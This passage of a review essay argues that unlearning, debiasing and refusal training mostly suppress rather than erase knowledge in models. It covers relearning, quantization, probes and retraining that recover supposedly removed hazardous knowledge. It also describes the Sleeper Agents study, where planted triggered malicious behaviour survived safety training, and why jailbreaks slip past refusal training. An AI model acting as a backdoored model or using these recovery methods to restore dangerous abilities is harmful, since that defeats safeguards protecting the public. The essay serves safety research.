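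Researchers trained small networks to recognise the faces of ten celebrities, then tried to make them forget one. The simplest method, called hiding, deleted that person from the list of possible answers. Another was gradient ascent. The researchers' own method added random noise to the weights, with more noise in those that mattered less for recognising the other faces.

| Method | Errors on new images | Errors on the forgotten person | Errors on the other people |
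|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 18.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 18.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Hiding | 18.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Added noise | 21.0% | 100% | 3.3% |

By these measures, gradient ascent was as good as retraining. But when the researchers trained the networks on the forgotten images again, those altered by gradient ascent or hiding quickly regained perfect performance. The networks with added noise took longer, closer to the time needed by a network never trained on the images.

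The researchers also showed that a high error rate can be the wrong goal. When they tried to forget only 100 of a person's images, the retrained reference misclassified just 15.3% of them, because it could still recognise the person from the other pictures. The hiding method misclassified all 100. If an unlearned model does worse than the retrained reference on certain images, the difference reveals that those images were treated differently. Golatkar and colleagues called this the Streisand effect, after the way an attempt to hide something can draw attention to it. Retraining the network with random labels for the forgotten images had this effect, because the network's confidence on them was close to pure guessing, while its confidence on ordinary unseen images was not.

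Their own method reduced the information left in the weights, but they had no proof that it removed everything. They calculated an upper limit on what remained, which was about 458,000 nats (660,000 bits) for one forgotten category of small photographs. The true amount may be far smaller, but a limit that high can't rule out that the information was only suppressed.

### The model that forgot Harry Potter

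In October 2023, Eldan and Russinovich, in *Who's Harry Potter?*, applied unlearning to a full-sized chatbot, Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned it on text in which generic continuations replaced the ones specific to the Harry Potter books. Before fine-tuning, the model answered "Who is Harry Potter?" by describing the hero of J.K. Rowling's novels. Afterwards, it said he was a British actor, writer and director. It also said Harry Potter's two best friends were a talking cat and a dragon.

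To measure the effect of their unlearning method, Eldan and Russinovich had a larger model, GPT-4, score the chatbot's continuations of Harry Potter passages for "familiarity" with the series. A continuation got the top score if it contained names or other details unique to the books that weren't in the prompt. This tested only the chatbot's outputs and didn't compare them with those of a model retrained without the books. Eldan and Russinovich described their own method as approximate unlearning.

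*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* ran a wider set of tests on the same model in February 2024. One test told the model that it knew everything about the series, and another gave it a one-paragraph plot summary. Measured by the familiarity score, the unlearning held up fairly well. But the altered model answered questions on the books about as well as the original did, and probes could read the relevant knowledge from its internal states about as easily as from the original's.

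Other researchers soon reported similar problems. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), a note published that March, concluded that removing Harry Potter from a language model was harder than reported. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), a model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter still answered when asked in Russian. It replied, in Russian, that Harry Potter was a fictional character created by J.K. Rowling and that Severus Snape taught at a school of magic. The model could not have worked this out from the question, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights.

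*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) showed that a model can pass an output test for unlearning without any change to its weights. The paper used filters and instructions around an unmodified model instead of unlearning. When asked about the device that lets Hermione travel in time, one such model claimed never to have heard of it, and its reply included stage directions for an innocent blink and a wink. The reply counted as a correct example of unlearning.

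### Knowledge that returned with rounding

People often quantize language models, which means storing their weights with fewer digits to save memory. In 4-bit quantization, each stored weight can take only 16 values. This usually makes a model slightly worse, but *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that it could also reverse unlearning. After quantization, one model again retained about 89% of the knowledge it had supposedly forgotten.

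This happens because unlearning changes the weights only slightly. Suppose a weight is 0.4213 in the original model and 0.4172 after unlearning. Rounded to the nearest tenth, both become 0.4. If this happens to most of the weights, the rounded unlearned model is nearly the same as the rounded original, which still contains the knowledge.

Recovery by rounding is stronger evidence of suppression than a successful jailbreak or relearning test, where the prompt or the extra training might supply some of the answer. Rounding uses only the unlearned model's own weights, so the knowledge must have been in them. A user who rounds the weights just to run the model on a cheaper computer could also bring the unlearned material back by accident.

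Larger changes would prevent the two models from rounding to the same values, but would risk damaging the model's other abilities, so developers keep the changes small. Most tests of unlearning also reward small changes, because the tests score a model on both what it has forgotten and what it still does well.

### A concept detached from its prompt

Image generators turn a written prompt into a vector, which guides them as they gradually turn random noise into a picture. Artists and others have asked for certain styles, people or objects to be removed from these generators. *Unlearning or Concealment?* (Sharma et al., 2024) examined removal methods and concluded that they had mostly broken the link between the concept and its prompt, leaving the generator still able to produce the concept.

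The usual test of unlearning is poorly suited to showing what remains in a model. *One-Point Contraction* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2025) had a small generator that makes pictures of a chosen category unlearn aeroplanes, then requested aeroplanes and ran a separate classifier on the results. After an existing unlearning method called SalUn, the classifier did not recognise 99.99% of the pictures as aeroplanes, practically the same as the 99.97% for a retrained generator. But this test only measures what the label "aeroplane" now produces, so a generator that had merely lost the connection between the label and the picture would do equally well.

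### Restoring forgotten categories

In their main experiments, Jung and colleagues applied 14 unlearning methods to image classifiers trained on two standard collections, one of small photographs and one of house numbers. A classifier's last layer converts a vector of features into a category. The researchers looked for a linear map, a fixed table of multipliers, that would turn the unlearned network's feature vectors back into the original network's. They calculated it from a small set of images that included none of the forgotten ones.

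When applied to the forgotten images, this map restored accuracy to within 5–15% of the original network's, and it took only seconds to calculate. (A 2026 revision gives the gap as a few per cent in its summary but still as 5–15% in its introduction.) The map was learned from other images, so it could hardly have contained the forgotten images' labels. The features must still have separated those images by category, in an arrangement that the last layer could no longer use.

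Their alternative pulls the features of all the forgotten images to zero, where the last layer can no longer favour one category over another. They report that only this method withstood both their linear map and relearning. However, a network that had never seen a picture of a bird would not place all birds at the same point. The researchers acknowledge that they put thorough forgetting ahead of resembling a retrained model. Their method may make the forgotten images hard to recover, but it fails the retraining definition and could make those images identifiable as forgotten, as Golatkar and colleagues warned.

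In February 2026, Jang, Lee and colleagues, in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 methods on a larger image classifier. It had already learned from a collection covering about 21,000 categories before they fine-tuned it on ten. After each method had made the classifier forget one of the ten, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an internal state as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. They identified the features that responded mainly to the forgotten category and changed their values as follows:

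*h*′ = *h*ᵤ + *α*(*h*ₒ − *h*ᵤ)

Here *h*ᵤ is the feature's value in the unlearned classifier and *h*ₒ its value in the original. Setting *α* = 1 would copy the original value, but the researchers used *α* = 10, which overshoots it considerably. They then ran the unlearned classifier's remaining layers on the result. If the classifier recognised the forgotten category again, they counted this as suppression.

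The table gives the accuracy on the forgotten category before and after restoration at the tenth layer, for some of the methods.

| Method | Birds, before | Birds, after | Petrol pumps, before | Petrol pumps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% | 0% | 95.9% |
| SalUn | 0% | 96.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| EU-K (resetting layers) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
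| Retraining without the category | 0% | 99.4% | 0% | 99.0% |

Jang and colleagues concluded that most of the methods only suppress, but the last row makes that conclusion less secure. The test also restored the forgotten category in the retrained model, which is supposed to be the standard of success. They explain that retraining began from the classifier's earlier training, which had already given it useful features for recognising birds and petrol pumps. If so, the retrained model was never free of the information, because the retraining didn't go back far enough, and those features don't show that unlearning failed to match it.

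The test also adds information to the altered classifier by feeding it features from the original at up to ten times the difference between them, and some of the recovered accuracy may come from the size of this addition. A score of zero is also inconclusive, because layers that have been reset may not respond to the original classifier's features. Jung and colleagues' linear map is better evidence for suppression in this respect, because it starts from what the unlearned network computes about the forgotten images. It still needs a comparison with a network that never saw those images, because a network can often separate unfamiliar categories using features it learned from other categories.

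### Evidence for the person who asked

A person who requests deletion can't run these tests without the model's weights, so they have to take the company's word for it. In November 2026, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh proposed adding "auditability" to the usual measures of unlearning in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*. They wanted the company to be able to produce evidence that it had acted on a request.

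Their evidence is a comparison between the original model and the unlearned one. For each answer in the data, they calculate the gap

*G* = average of [log *p*ₒ(word) − log *p*ᵤ(word)]

where *p*ₒ and *p*ᵤ are the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to each successive word. *G* is large if unlearning has made the answer much less likely. The audit score is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from the forget set has a larger gap than one from the retain set, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

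If an unlearning method leaves too small a gap, further training widens it, with a target of at least 6 for the forget set. A gap of 6 makes each word about 400 times less likely on average. In one of the main tests on questions about invented authors, the average audit score for eleven existing methods rose from 0.944 to 0.997. But a wide gap can also reveal the deletion, because an unlearned model tends to respond unusually to the forgotten questions.

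To hide this, the system the public would use has the original model draft each answer and uses the unlearned model only to check it. If the gap for a draft is too large, the system discards it and has the original model try again, up to three times, without the words that caused the rejection. When asked whether one invented geologist held a teaching post, the original model named her university, while the new system said she had no ties to any educational institution.

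The work shows by experiment that two models assign different probabilities to the forgotten answers and that outsiders who see only the system's replies have difficulty detecting which answers it has withheld. It contains no theorem about deletion. The method is suppression by design, because the original model stays in use with everything it learned from the deleted data. It also depends on the company keeping both models' weights secret. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that someone who obtained the weights might use the widened gap between the models' probabilities to extract the data that people had asked to have deleted, and they advise against using the method for models with published weights.

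Outsiders also have to trust the score, because the company calculates it from two models that only it can inspect. Exact retraining wouldn't remove the need for trust. A company could publish a record of its training steps, but Tiwary and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such a record can be forged by reordering the data. Cryptography can prove that a computer ran a particular procedure, which helps if the procedure is retraining without the data. If it is gradient ascent, the proof would show only that the company ran a method that may have left the data's influence in place.

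## What remained behind refusals and other safety training?

A deletion request concerns particular data that a company can identify. AI safety researchers have a less definite target, the dangerous abilities that a model may pick up from ordinary text on programming, chemistry and biology. They usually guard against these abilities by training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

### What refusal training rewards

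The simplest form of refusal training is fine-tuning on examples in which a refusal follows a dangerous request. Developers also use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of replies to favour the one that people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with the help of a separate model that predicts people's ratings. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only the pairs. It minimises

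*L* = −E[log *σ*(*β* log *P* − *β* log *N*)]

*P* is the probability that the model now gives the preferred reply, divided by the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives it. *N* is the same ratio for the rejected reply. The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, *β* sets how much the ratios count, and E is the average over all the pairs.

Suppose the preferred reply to a question about a toxin is a refusal and the rejected reply is a correct answer. At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the probability of the refusal from 1% to 50% and lowers the probability of the answer from 50% to 1%, *P* is 50 and *N* is 0.02. With *β* at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.38.

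As with gradient ascent, the loss depends only on the model's probabilities. A model that had lost its knowledge of toxins could get the same loss as one that kept the knowledge and refused to answer. Learning to refuse usually takes a smaller change to the weights, because the model only has to recognise the kind of request. Each pair's effect on the weights is also proportional to 1 − *σ*, which falls from 0.5 to 0.31 in this example, so once a model refuses reliably, further training hardly changes it.

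Refusal training therefore does not directly push a model to erase knowledge from its weights. It might still erase knowledge as a side effect, and finding out requires experiments.

### A wrapper around an intact ability

Nobody has a full list of what a large chatbot can do, which makes it hard to tell whether fine-tuning has removed an ability. Jain and colleagues therefore used small models and designed the tasks themselves. In their main experiment, a model learned to answer questions about strings of letters, such as how many times the letter *a* occurred. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count only *b*.

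Jain and colleagues made many of the fine-tuning strings contain exactly one more *b* than *a*. A model that can already count *a*s can get the number of *b*s in these strings by counting the *a*s and adding one. The fine-tuned model then computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *f* is the original ability and *g* is the small addition, which they call the wrapper.

Models that had seen very few questions about *b* in their original training took this shortcut. They did well on strings with the regularity and badly on strings without it. They also stopped giving correct answers when asked to count *a*, so the old ability would have seemed gone from their outputs. But a probe could still read the number of *a*s from their internal states. When the researchers disabled 5 to 15 neurons (the small computing units inside a layer), the models counted *a* correctly again and got worse at the new task.

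Brief further training also revived the ability. A comparison model that had learned to count *b* without first learning to count *a* needed about 4,500 steps to count *a* perfectly. It succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. Fine-tuned models that had seen plenty of questions about *b* in their original training needed between 100 and 1,000 steps. Those that had seen very few needed about 3,000, a saving of only a third by Ebbinghaus's measure.

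The learning rate of the fine-tuning mattered too. The old ability survived almost untouched at a hundredth of the original training rate, but at a tenth it was sometimes harder to read with probes. The lower rate is more realistic, because developers commonly fine-tune at low rates.

The planted regularity weakens the comparison with refusals, because it made it useful for the models to keep counting *a*. A chatbot doesn't need to know how to make a toxin to decline a question about one. A second experiment came closer to refusal training by teaching models to stop doing something.

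### The forbidden plot twist

Jain and colleagues trained small language models to write children's stories with requested features, such as foreshadowing, a bad ending or a plot twist. They then fine-tuned the models not to write twists, using three variants of the training data at two learning rates. Afterward, they trained the models to write twists again and used a separate classifier to measure what share of the new stories contained one. The control was a model originally trained on stories without twists.

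| Training against twists | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, higher rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation, higher rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and mix-and-match, higher rate | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering, lower rate | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering and randomisation, lower rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
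| Filtering and mix-and-match, lower rate | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control: never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Every fine-tuned model was ahead of the control after 30 steps and after 300. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up with most of them, so the difference was in how fast they learned, as it was with the adoptees who relearned Korean.

Four of the six models had never fully stopped writing twists, which gave them a head start. The fairest comparison is between the control and the two models trained with randomisation, since all three started at 12%. After 30 steps, those two had reached 56% and 44%, and the control 31%. All but one of the percentages in the table are sixteenths rounded to whole numbers, so each may rest on as few as 16 stories. In that case, 56% against 31% is nine stories against five, and the fall from 88% to 50% in one row is probably noise.

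Two other measurements give firmer support. During the renewed training, the fine-tuned models' prediction error on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached. Probes of the fine-tuned models' internal states detected twists about as well as before fine-tuning when the lower rate was used, and only somewhat less well at the higher rate.

### Toxic language after preference training

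These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined GPT-2 medium, an early language model, before and after DPO training on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text, the model's automatic toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

Part of each layer in such a model works like a bank of detectors. Each detector compares the internal state *x* with a stored vector *k*. If the two match, it adds another stored vector, *v*, to the internal state:

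output = sum of *a*(*x*·*k*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ over all detectors *i*

The function *a* leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into numbers close to zero. Lee and colleagues found several *v* vectors that make insults and swear words more likely.

After DPO, those vectors were still there. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, so the weights had hardly changed. But many tiny changes in the earlier layers added up to a shift in *x*, so it matched the toxic detectors less often. If *x*·*k* was 0.4 for one detector and the shift contributed −0.5, the result would be −0.1, and the detector would add almost nothing. The researchers tested this explanation by making the detectors respond again. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model predicted general text no worse than it had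 after DPO.

In this model, training made small changes across many layers, whereas Jain and colleagues had traced the change in theirs to a few neurons. Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect that the results differ because preference training penalizes departures from the original model, which ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't. The original ability survived in both studies, but "wrapper" may therefore not describe every kind of safety training. The findings also might not apply to a modern chatbot's knowledge of biology, since toxicity in a small early model is mostly a matter of word choice.

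### How long a suppressed ability lasts

An ability that a model no longer uses might eventually fade. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long this takes. They trained small models on an artificial language whose grammar has several interchangeable rules for expressing each symbol. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only some of these rules, typically half.

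The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules but could still interpret them. When the deleted rules appeared earlier in a text, the models still predicted the next symbol nearly as well as is theoretically possible. They kept this ability for many times more steps than they had taken to stop producing the rules.

Luo and colleagues attribute the delay to how the weights move. While the output is still adapting, successive steps push the weights in much the same direction, so the distance they travel grows as *ηt*, where *η* is the learning rate and *t* the number of steps. Afterwards, the weights move mainly because of random differences between batches of data. These steps partly cancel out, so the distance grows only as *η*√*t*. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time needed to suppress a behaviour but quadruple that needed to lose the ability behind it. Results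 at three learning rates fitted both predictions.

In another experiment, the training stopped pushing against a deleted rule once the model had become unlikely to use it. The old ability faded as fast as it had under continued pressure, so the fading was a by-product of random movement in the weights. A penalty for moving away from the original weights delayed the fading and could prevent it.

A model trained on English and French and then on English alone behaved similarly. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its internal states began to lose French only after about 100. The model recovered French immediately if French text returned before that point, but relearned it much more slowly if the text returned later.

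So fine-tuning can remove an ability if it continues long enough, at least in small models. When Luo and colleagues trained two larger code-writing models to follow a particular formatting style, they found a similar delay only in limited cases. They did not test refusals or reinforcement learning. Still, their account fits Jain and colleagues' results, since brief fine-tuning at a low learning rate would end long before the ability had faded.

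### A planted behaviour that outlasted safety training

According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues planted a harmful behaviour in models to see whether safety training would remove it. The models in this 2024 work, "Sleeper Agents", behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and then pursued a malicious goal.

This behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their trigger, so they looked safe in tests but still had the harmful behaviour. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiments can't show how often it arises by itself. They do show that good behaviour after safety training is weak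 evidence that an earlier tendency has gone.

### Unlearning as a stronger remedy

Safety researchers who hoped unlearning would protect better than refusals often tested it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and computer security that stand in for hazardous knowledge. One of the leading methods was RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains a model so that hazardous text pushes its internal states at certain layers in a random direction, while other text produces the same states as before training.

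RMU could reduce accuracy on WMDP to around the level of guessing. But like refusal training, its training objective doesn't require removing the knowledge. A model can meet it by detecting a hazardous topic and scrambling its own processing.

Deeb and Roger set out to measure how much knowledge such methods leave behind. Under their strict definition, knowledge is removed only if *I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*), the information that the unlearned weights carry about an answer, is zero. For a question with two equally likely answers, *I* is 1 bit if the weights settle it completely. Computing *I* directly would require training many models on altered histories. But using the weights to answer such questions better than by guessing is enough to show that *I* is above zero. Getting 90% right, for example, requires at least 0.53 bits per question.

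To recover any remaining answers without teaching them to the unlearned model, Deeb and Roger retrained it on some facts and tested it on others that those facts don't reveal. They divided each collection into five parts of 157 questions, using four for retraining and one for the test. The retraining can't teach the model the answers in the fifth part, but it can undo a general tendency to withhold answers of that kind.

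Deeb and Roger checked this reasoning with invented people and random birth years. They trained a model that had never seen these facts on four of five parts of the data, and it got at most 31.2% of the fifth part right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Real facts are harder to separate, so they filtered WMDP, where several questions drew on the same information, and split a general knowledge test by subject.

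They applied three methods to Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights: gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For the main results, they used only settings that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but tested them as multiple-choice questions, so that a method couldn't succeed by suppressing a single format. The measure was

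recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate overstates how much information remained, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, while guessing alone would give a rate of 36%. The unlearned model would then have recovered about 81% of the original model's margin over guessing.

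Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on other material dropped to 25%, retraining still restored much of the knowledge it was meant to remove. This suggests that the methods weren't held back just by the retain set, which protects knowledge that overlaps with what is to be removed. To see whether retraining could also expose selective hiding, they built a model that withheld the birthdays of some invented people while giving those of others. Retraining raised accuracy on the withheld birthdays from 35% to 83%.

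A high recovery rate is strong evidence of suppression, but a low one doesn't prove removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that most of the hazardous knowledge models had supposedly unlearned could be recovered, much as it could after refusal training.

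### Refusal and unlearning compared

Later work suggests that unlearning can hold up better than refusal training in some conditions. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model fine-tuned on facts about 200 invented authors. They tried to make it forget ten of the authors, either with unlearning methods such as gradient ascent or by training it to decline questions about them. They then trained it further on similarly worded questions about other authors and checked whether the forgotten names came back.

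The models trained to decline had stopped giving the names sooner, but nearly all the names returned within a few steps. Names also returned in the unlearned models, though consistently fewer. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers, and a separate test still drew out about 90% of the names. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, that figure dropped to 30% after 25 steps and later to zero. This is a real improvement on their test, but it doesn't establish that the names had been removed from the weights.

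Testing on invented facts may also make unlearning look better than it is. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, birthdays that a model had learned through fine-tuning were much harder to recover after unlearning than facts from its original training. The recovery rate for the birthdays was below 35% after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, but still high after RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) gives a similar warning about models that handle both images and text, because many tests of these models use made-up people and places. Unlearning such material may just undo the fine-tuning that introduced it. The advantage that Yoon and colleagues measured might therefore be smaller for hazardous knowledge from a model's original training.

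### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

A more direct approach is never to teach the model the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filter first checked for technical terms, and more than 90% of documents passed without further review. In one version, a trained classifier then reviewed some of the rest, while a stricter version discarded every document that failed the first check. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

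Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together and had to assign a probability to each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not decline.

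The researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, whereas further training had typically undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Even harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly weakened circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal states on dangerous topics, but it left the filtered models unchanged.

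Filtering comes close to removal as defined here, because the model was never trained on most of the material. But the filtered models could still use information supplied to them, and did well when a question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when further training was combined with supplied information.

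O'Brien and colleagues also taught the models false information about biological threats, expecting this to strengthen the protection. It brought no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the false documents familiarised the models with biology in general, which helped them guess the answers.

The evidence comes from factual questions and fairly small models, so it doesn't establish how well filtering training data would limit practical skills in a much larger model. Filtering also can't help with a model that already exists unless its developer can afford to retrain it.

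### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a less compute-intensive way to get a model that had never held the unwanted knowledge. They first asked what perfect unlearning would achieve if it changed only a model's outputs. They trained two small models, one on English and Korean and a reference model on English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model until its word probabilities almost exactly matched those of the reference model on both English and Korean text.

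By any test of its outputs, the bilingual model had now forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained it and the reference model on Korean, the bilingual model learned the language much faster. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the same reference, and it learned Korean at about the reference's speed. The two imitators had almost the same outputs, so the difference must have come from what remained in the bilingual model's weights. An experiment with arithmetic, in which the models were supposed to forget multiplication and division, gave the same result.

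Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs, and companies already use it to make models cheaper to run. Lee, Foote and colleagues proposed applying unlearning to a model and then distilling it into a fresh one. The new model learns the behavior in the old model's outputs, but mostly doesn't pick up knowledge that those outputs don't show. In some of their tests, the new model resisted relearning almost as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data.

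Starting from random weights takes a lot of computation, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

*θ*′ = (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*

Here *θ* is the unlearned model's weights, *N* is random noise and *β* sets the size of the noise. With *α* = 0, the weights stay unchanged. As *α* rises towards 1, less of the old model remains and the repair takes longer. At the strongest settings in the language and arithmetic tests, this method matched the resistance of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computation. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted, whereas perfect filtering would require checking all of it.

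The quality of the distilled model depends on the quality of the unlearning. In the arithmetic test, the model unlearned with RMU could still solve 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, and it solved only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, a skill it was meant to keep. The model distilled from it was less resistant than the others.

On WMDP, the method again slowed relearning in an existing model of about 2 billion weights, but the model scored 4.88% lower on average on a general knowledge test. Some other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. The researchers blame too little repair, since they distilled the model on text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data.

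## Are these one finding or several?

Debiasing, unlearning and refusal training all start from a model that already holds the unwanted material, unlike distillation into a fresh network. The argument that the three communities made one discovery is based on this shared starting point.

### A common mechanism

The argument is that developers can't directly measure a stereotype, the influence of a document or a dangerous ability, so they pick a number to stand in for it. They then change the model to lower that number while preserving its general performance. The smallest change that does both tends to block or redirect the unwanted material on its way to the output, leaving most of it in the model.

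The 2016 work on word embeddings used a word's projection on the gender direction as a stand-in for bias. In gradient ascent, the stand-in is the probability of the answers in the forget set, and in refusal training it is the probability of a refusal relative to an answer. Each is subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The examples used to compute the measure can also be too narrow. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) points out that unlearning a fixed forget set generalizes poorly to harmful requests outside it. It proposes specifying only what the model should keep and making it forget everything else.

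Protection usually enters as a second term in the formula that the method minimises. Ren and colleagues write the usual form for language models as

*L* = *L*(forget) + *λL*(retain)

where *λ* sets the weight given to the retain set. Bolukbasi and colleagues had used the same two-part form in 2016, in a softer version of their debiasing method. It looks for a table of multipliers *T* that minimises

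‖(*TW*)ᵀ(*TW*) − *W*ᵀ*W*‖² + *λ*‖(*TN*)ᵀ(*TB*)‖²

Here *W* contains all the word vectors, *N* the vectors of neutral words and *B* the gender direction. The first term grows if the method alters the similarities between words, and the second grows if neutral words still have a projection on the gender direction. When *λ* is very large, the method becomes the plain subtraction. But the formula protects the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist", among others, so the method preserved the grouping that Gonen and Goldberg later found.

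For linear methods, mathematicians can specify the smallest sufficient change exactly. If each vector has 300 coordinates, the *LEACE* formula flattens one dimension and keeps the other 299, along with any information about gender that a linear probe can't use. SPLINCE, a later variant described in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, also requires the vectors to keep their relationship to the main task's label.

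No such proof exists for a large neural network, but a made-up example shows why training might have the same effect. Suppose a model stores a fact in ten weights, each equal to 1. To score the answer, it adds them up and multiplies the sum by an eleventh weight, also equal to 1, so the score is 10. A developer who wants a score of zero can set the eleventh weight to zero, whereas clearing the fact itself would mean changing all ten of the others. Gradient training also changes the eleventh weight most, because a small change to it moves the score ten times as much as the same change to any other weight. If the developer trains in very small steps until the score is zero, the eleventh weight falls to 0 but the other ten fall only to about 0.95. Resetting the eleventh weight to 1 then restores 95% of the original score.

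In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found a comparable pattern in language models. They studied DPO, unlearning and fine-tuning on refusals, using small models and an artificial language. In this language, as in English, whether a request is safe depends on both the task and its object. Designing a bicycle is harmless, and so is explaining the history of bombs, but designing a bomb is not. All three methods changed the weights very little. These changes mainly affected unsafe requests, moving their internal states towards a layer's null space, the set of inputs that the layer's weights turn into zero. Jailbreaks worked because their internal states resembled those of safe requests and so weren't moved in this way. The researchers found supporting evidence in Llama chatbots. Ravfogel and colleagues' debiasing method also relies on a null space,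 but they calculated the projection themselves.

Ren and colleagues describe another result that fits this account. In one set of experiments, changing a randomly chosen part of a model made it "forget" just as effectively as changing the part thought to hold the knowledge. That would be surprising if the method deleted stored knowledge, but less so if it added a block, which could go in many places.

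### Limits of the mechanism

The protective term can't be the whole explanation, since Deeb and Roger recovered knowledge even when unlearning had badly damaged the model's other abilities. The example with eleven weights has no protective term either. Starting from the old weights and stopping as soon as the stand-in measure looks good may be enough to leave most of the material in place.

Suppression may also be a stage on the way to removal. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) moved a model's weights in a straight line from their original values to their unlearned ones and tested the model along the way. Little unlearning appeared until the weights had moved past a certain point. The model stopped reproducing texts word for word before it lost the knowledge in them. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that an unused ability outlasts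 the behaviour it supported, but eventually fades.

How much forgetting conflicts with protecting the rest of the model depends on the material. According to *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026), forgetting damages the rest of a model when the forget and retain sets affect the weights in similar ways. When their effects have little in common, some changes to the weights remove the target without harm. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* describes an extreme case in which a model learned some facts through fine-tuning, so restoring its earlier weights removes them without harming anything the earlier model knew. The paper also proves, under certain assumptions, that forgetting knowledge from the original training must do some harm. Stereotypes and dangerous knowledge usually come from the original training, so the conflict should be greater for them than for the invented authors in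 many unlearning tests.

The table compares the three cases.

| | Word embeddings | Unlearned data | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Gender stereotypes | Influence of a forget set | Dangerous abilities |
| Stand-in | Projection on the gender direction | Probability of the forgotten answers | Probability of refusing, or score on a test of hazardous knowledge |
| What developers protected | Similarities between words | Performance on a retain set | Closeness to the original model, general ability |
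| Test that exposed the remainder | Clustering, new classifiers | Relearning, rounding, other languages | Probes, further training, retraining on separate facts |
| Standard for true removal | None agreed | Match with the retrained reference | Recovery as costly as for a model that never had the ability |

### Three standards of success

The fields differ most in what would count as success. A stereotype in an embedding comes from the ordinary use of thousands of words, and much of that use is legitimate. Bolukbasi and colleagues noted that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar because of their subject matter. They wrote that an association more often mixes gender with other factors that are hard to separate, and nobody has a correct answer to check a method against.

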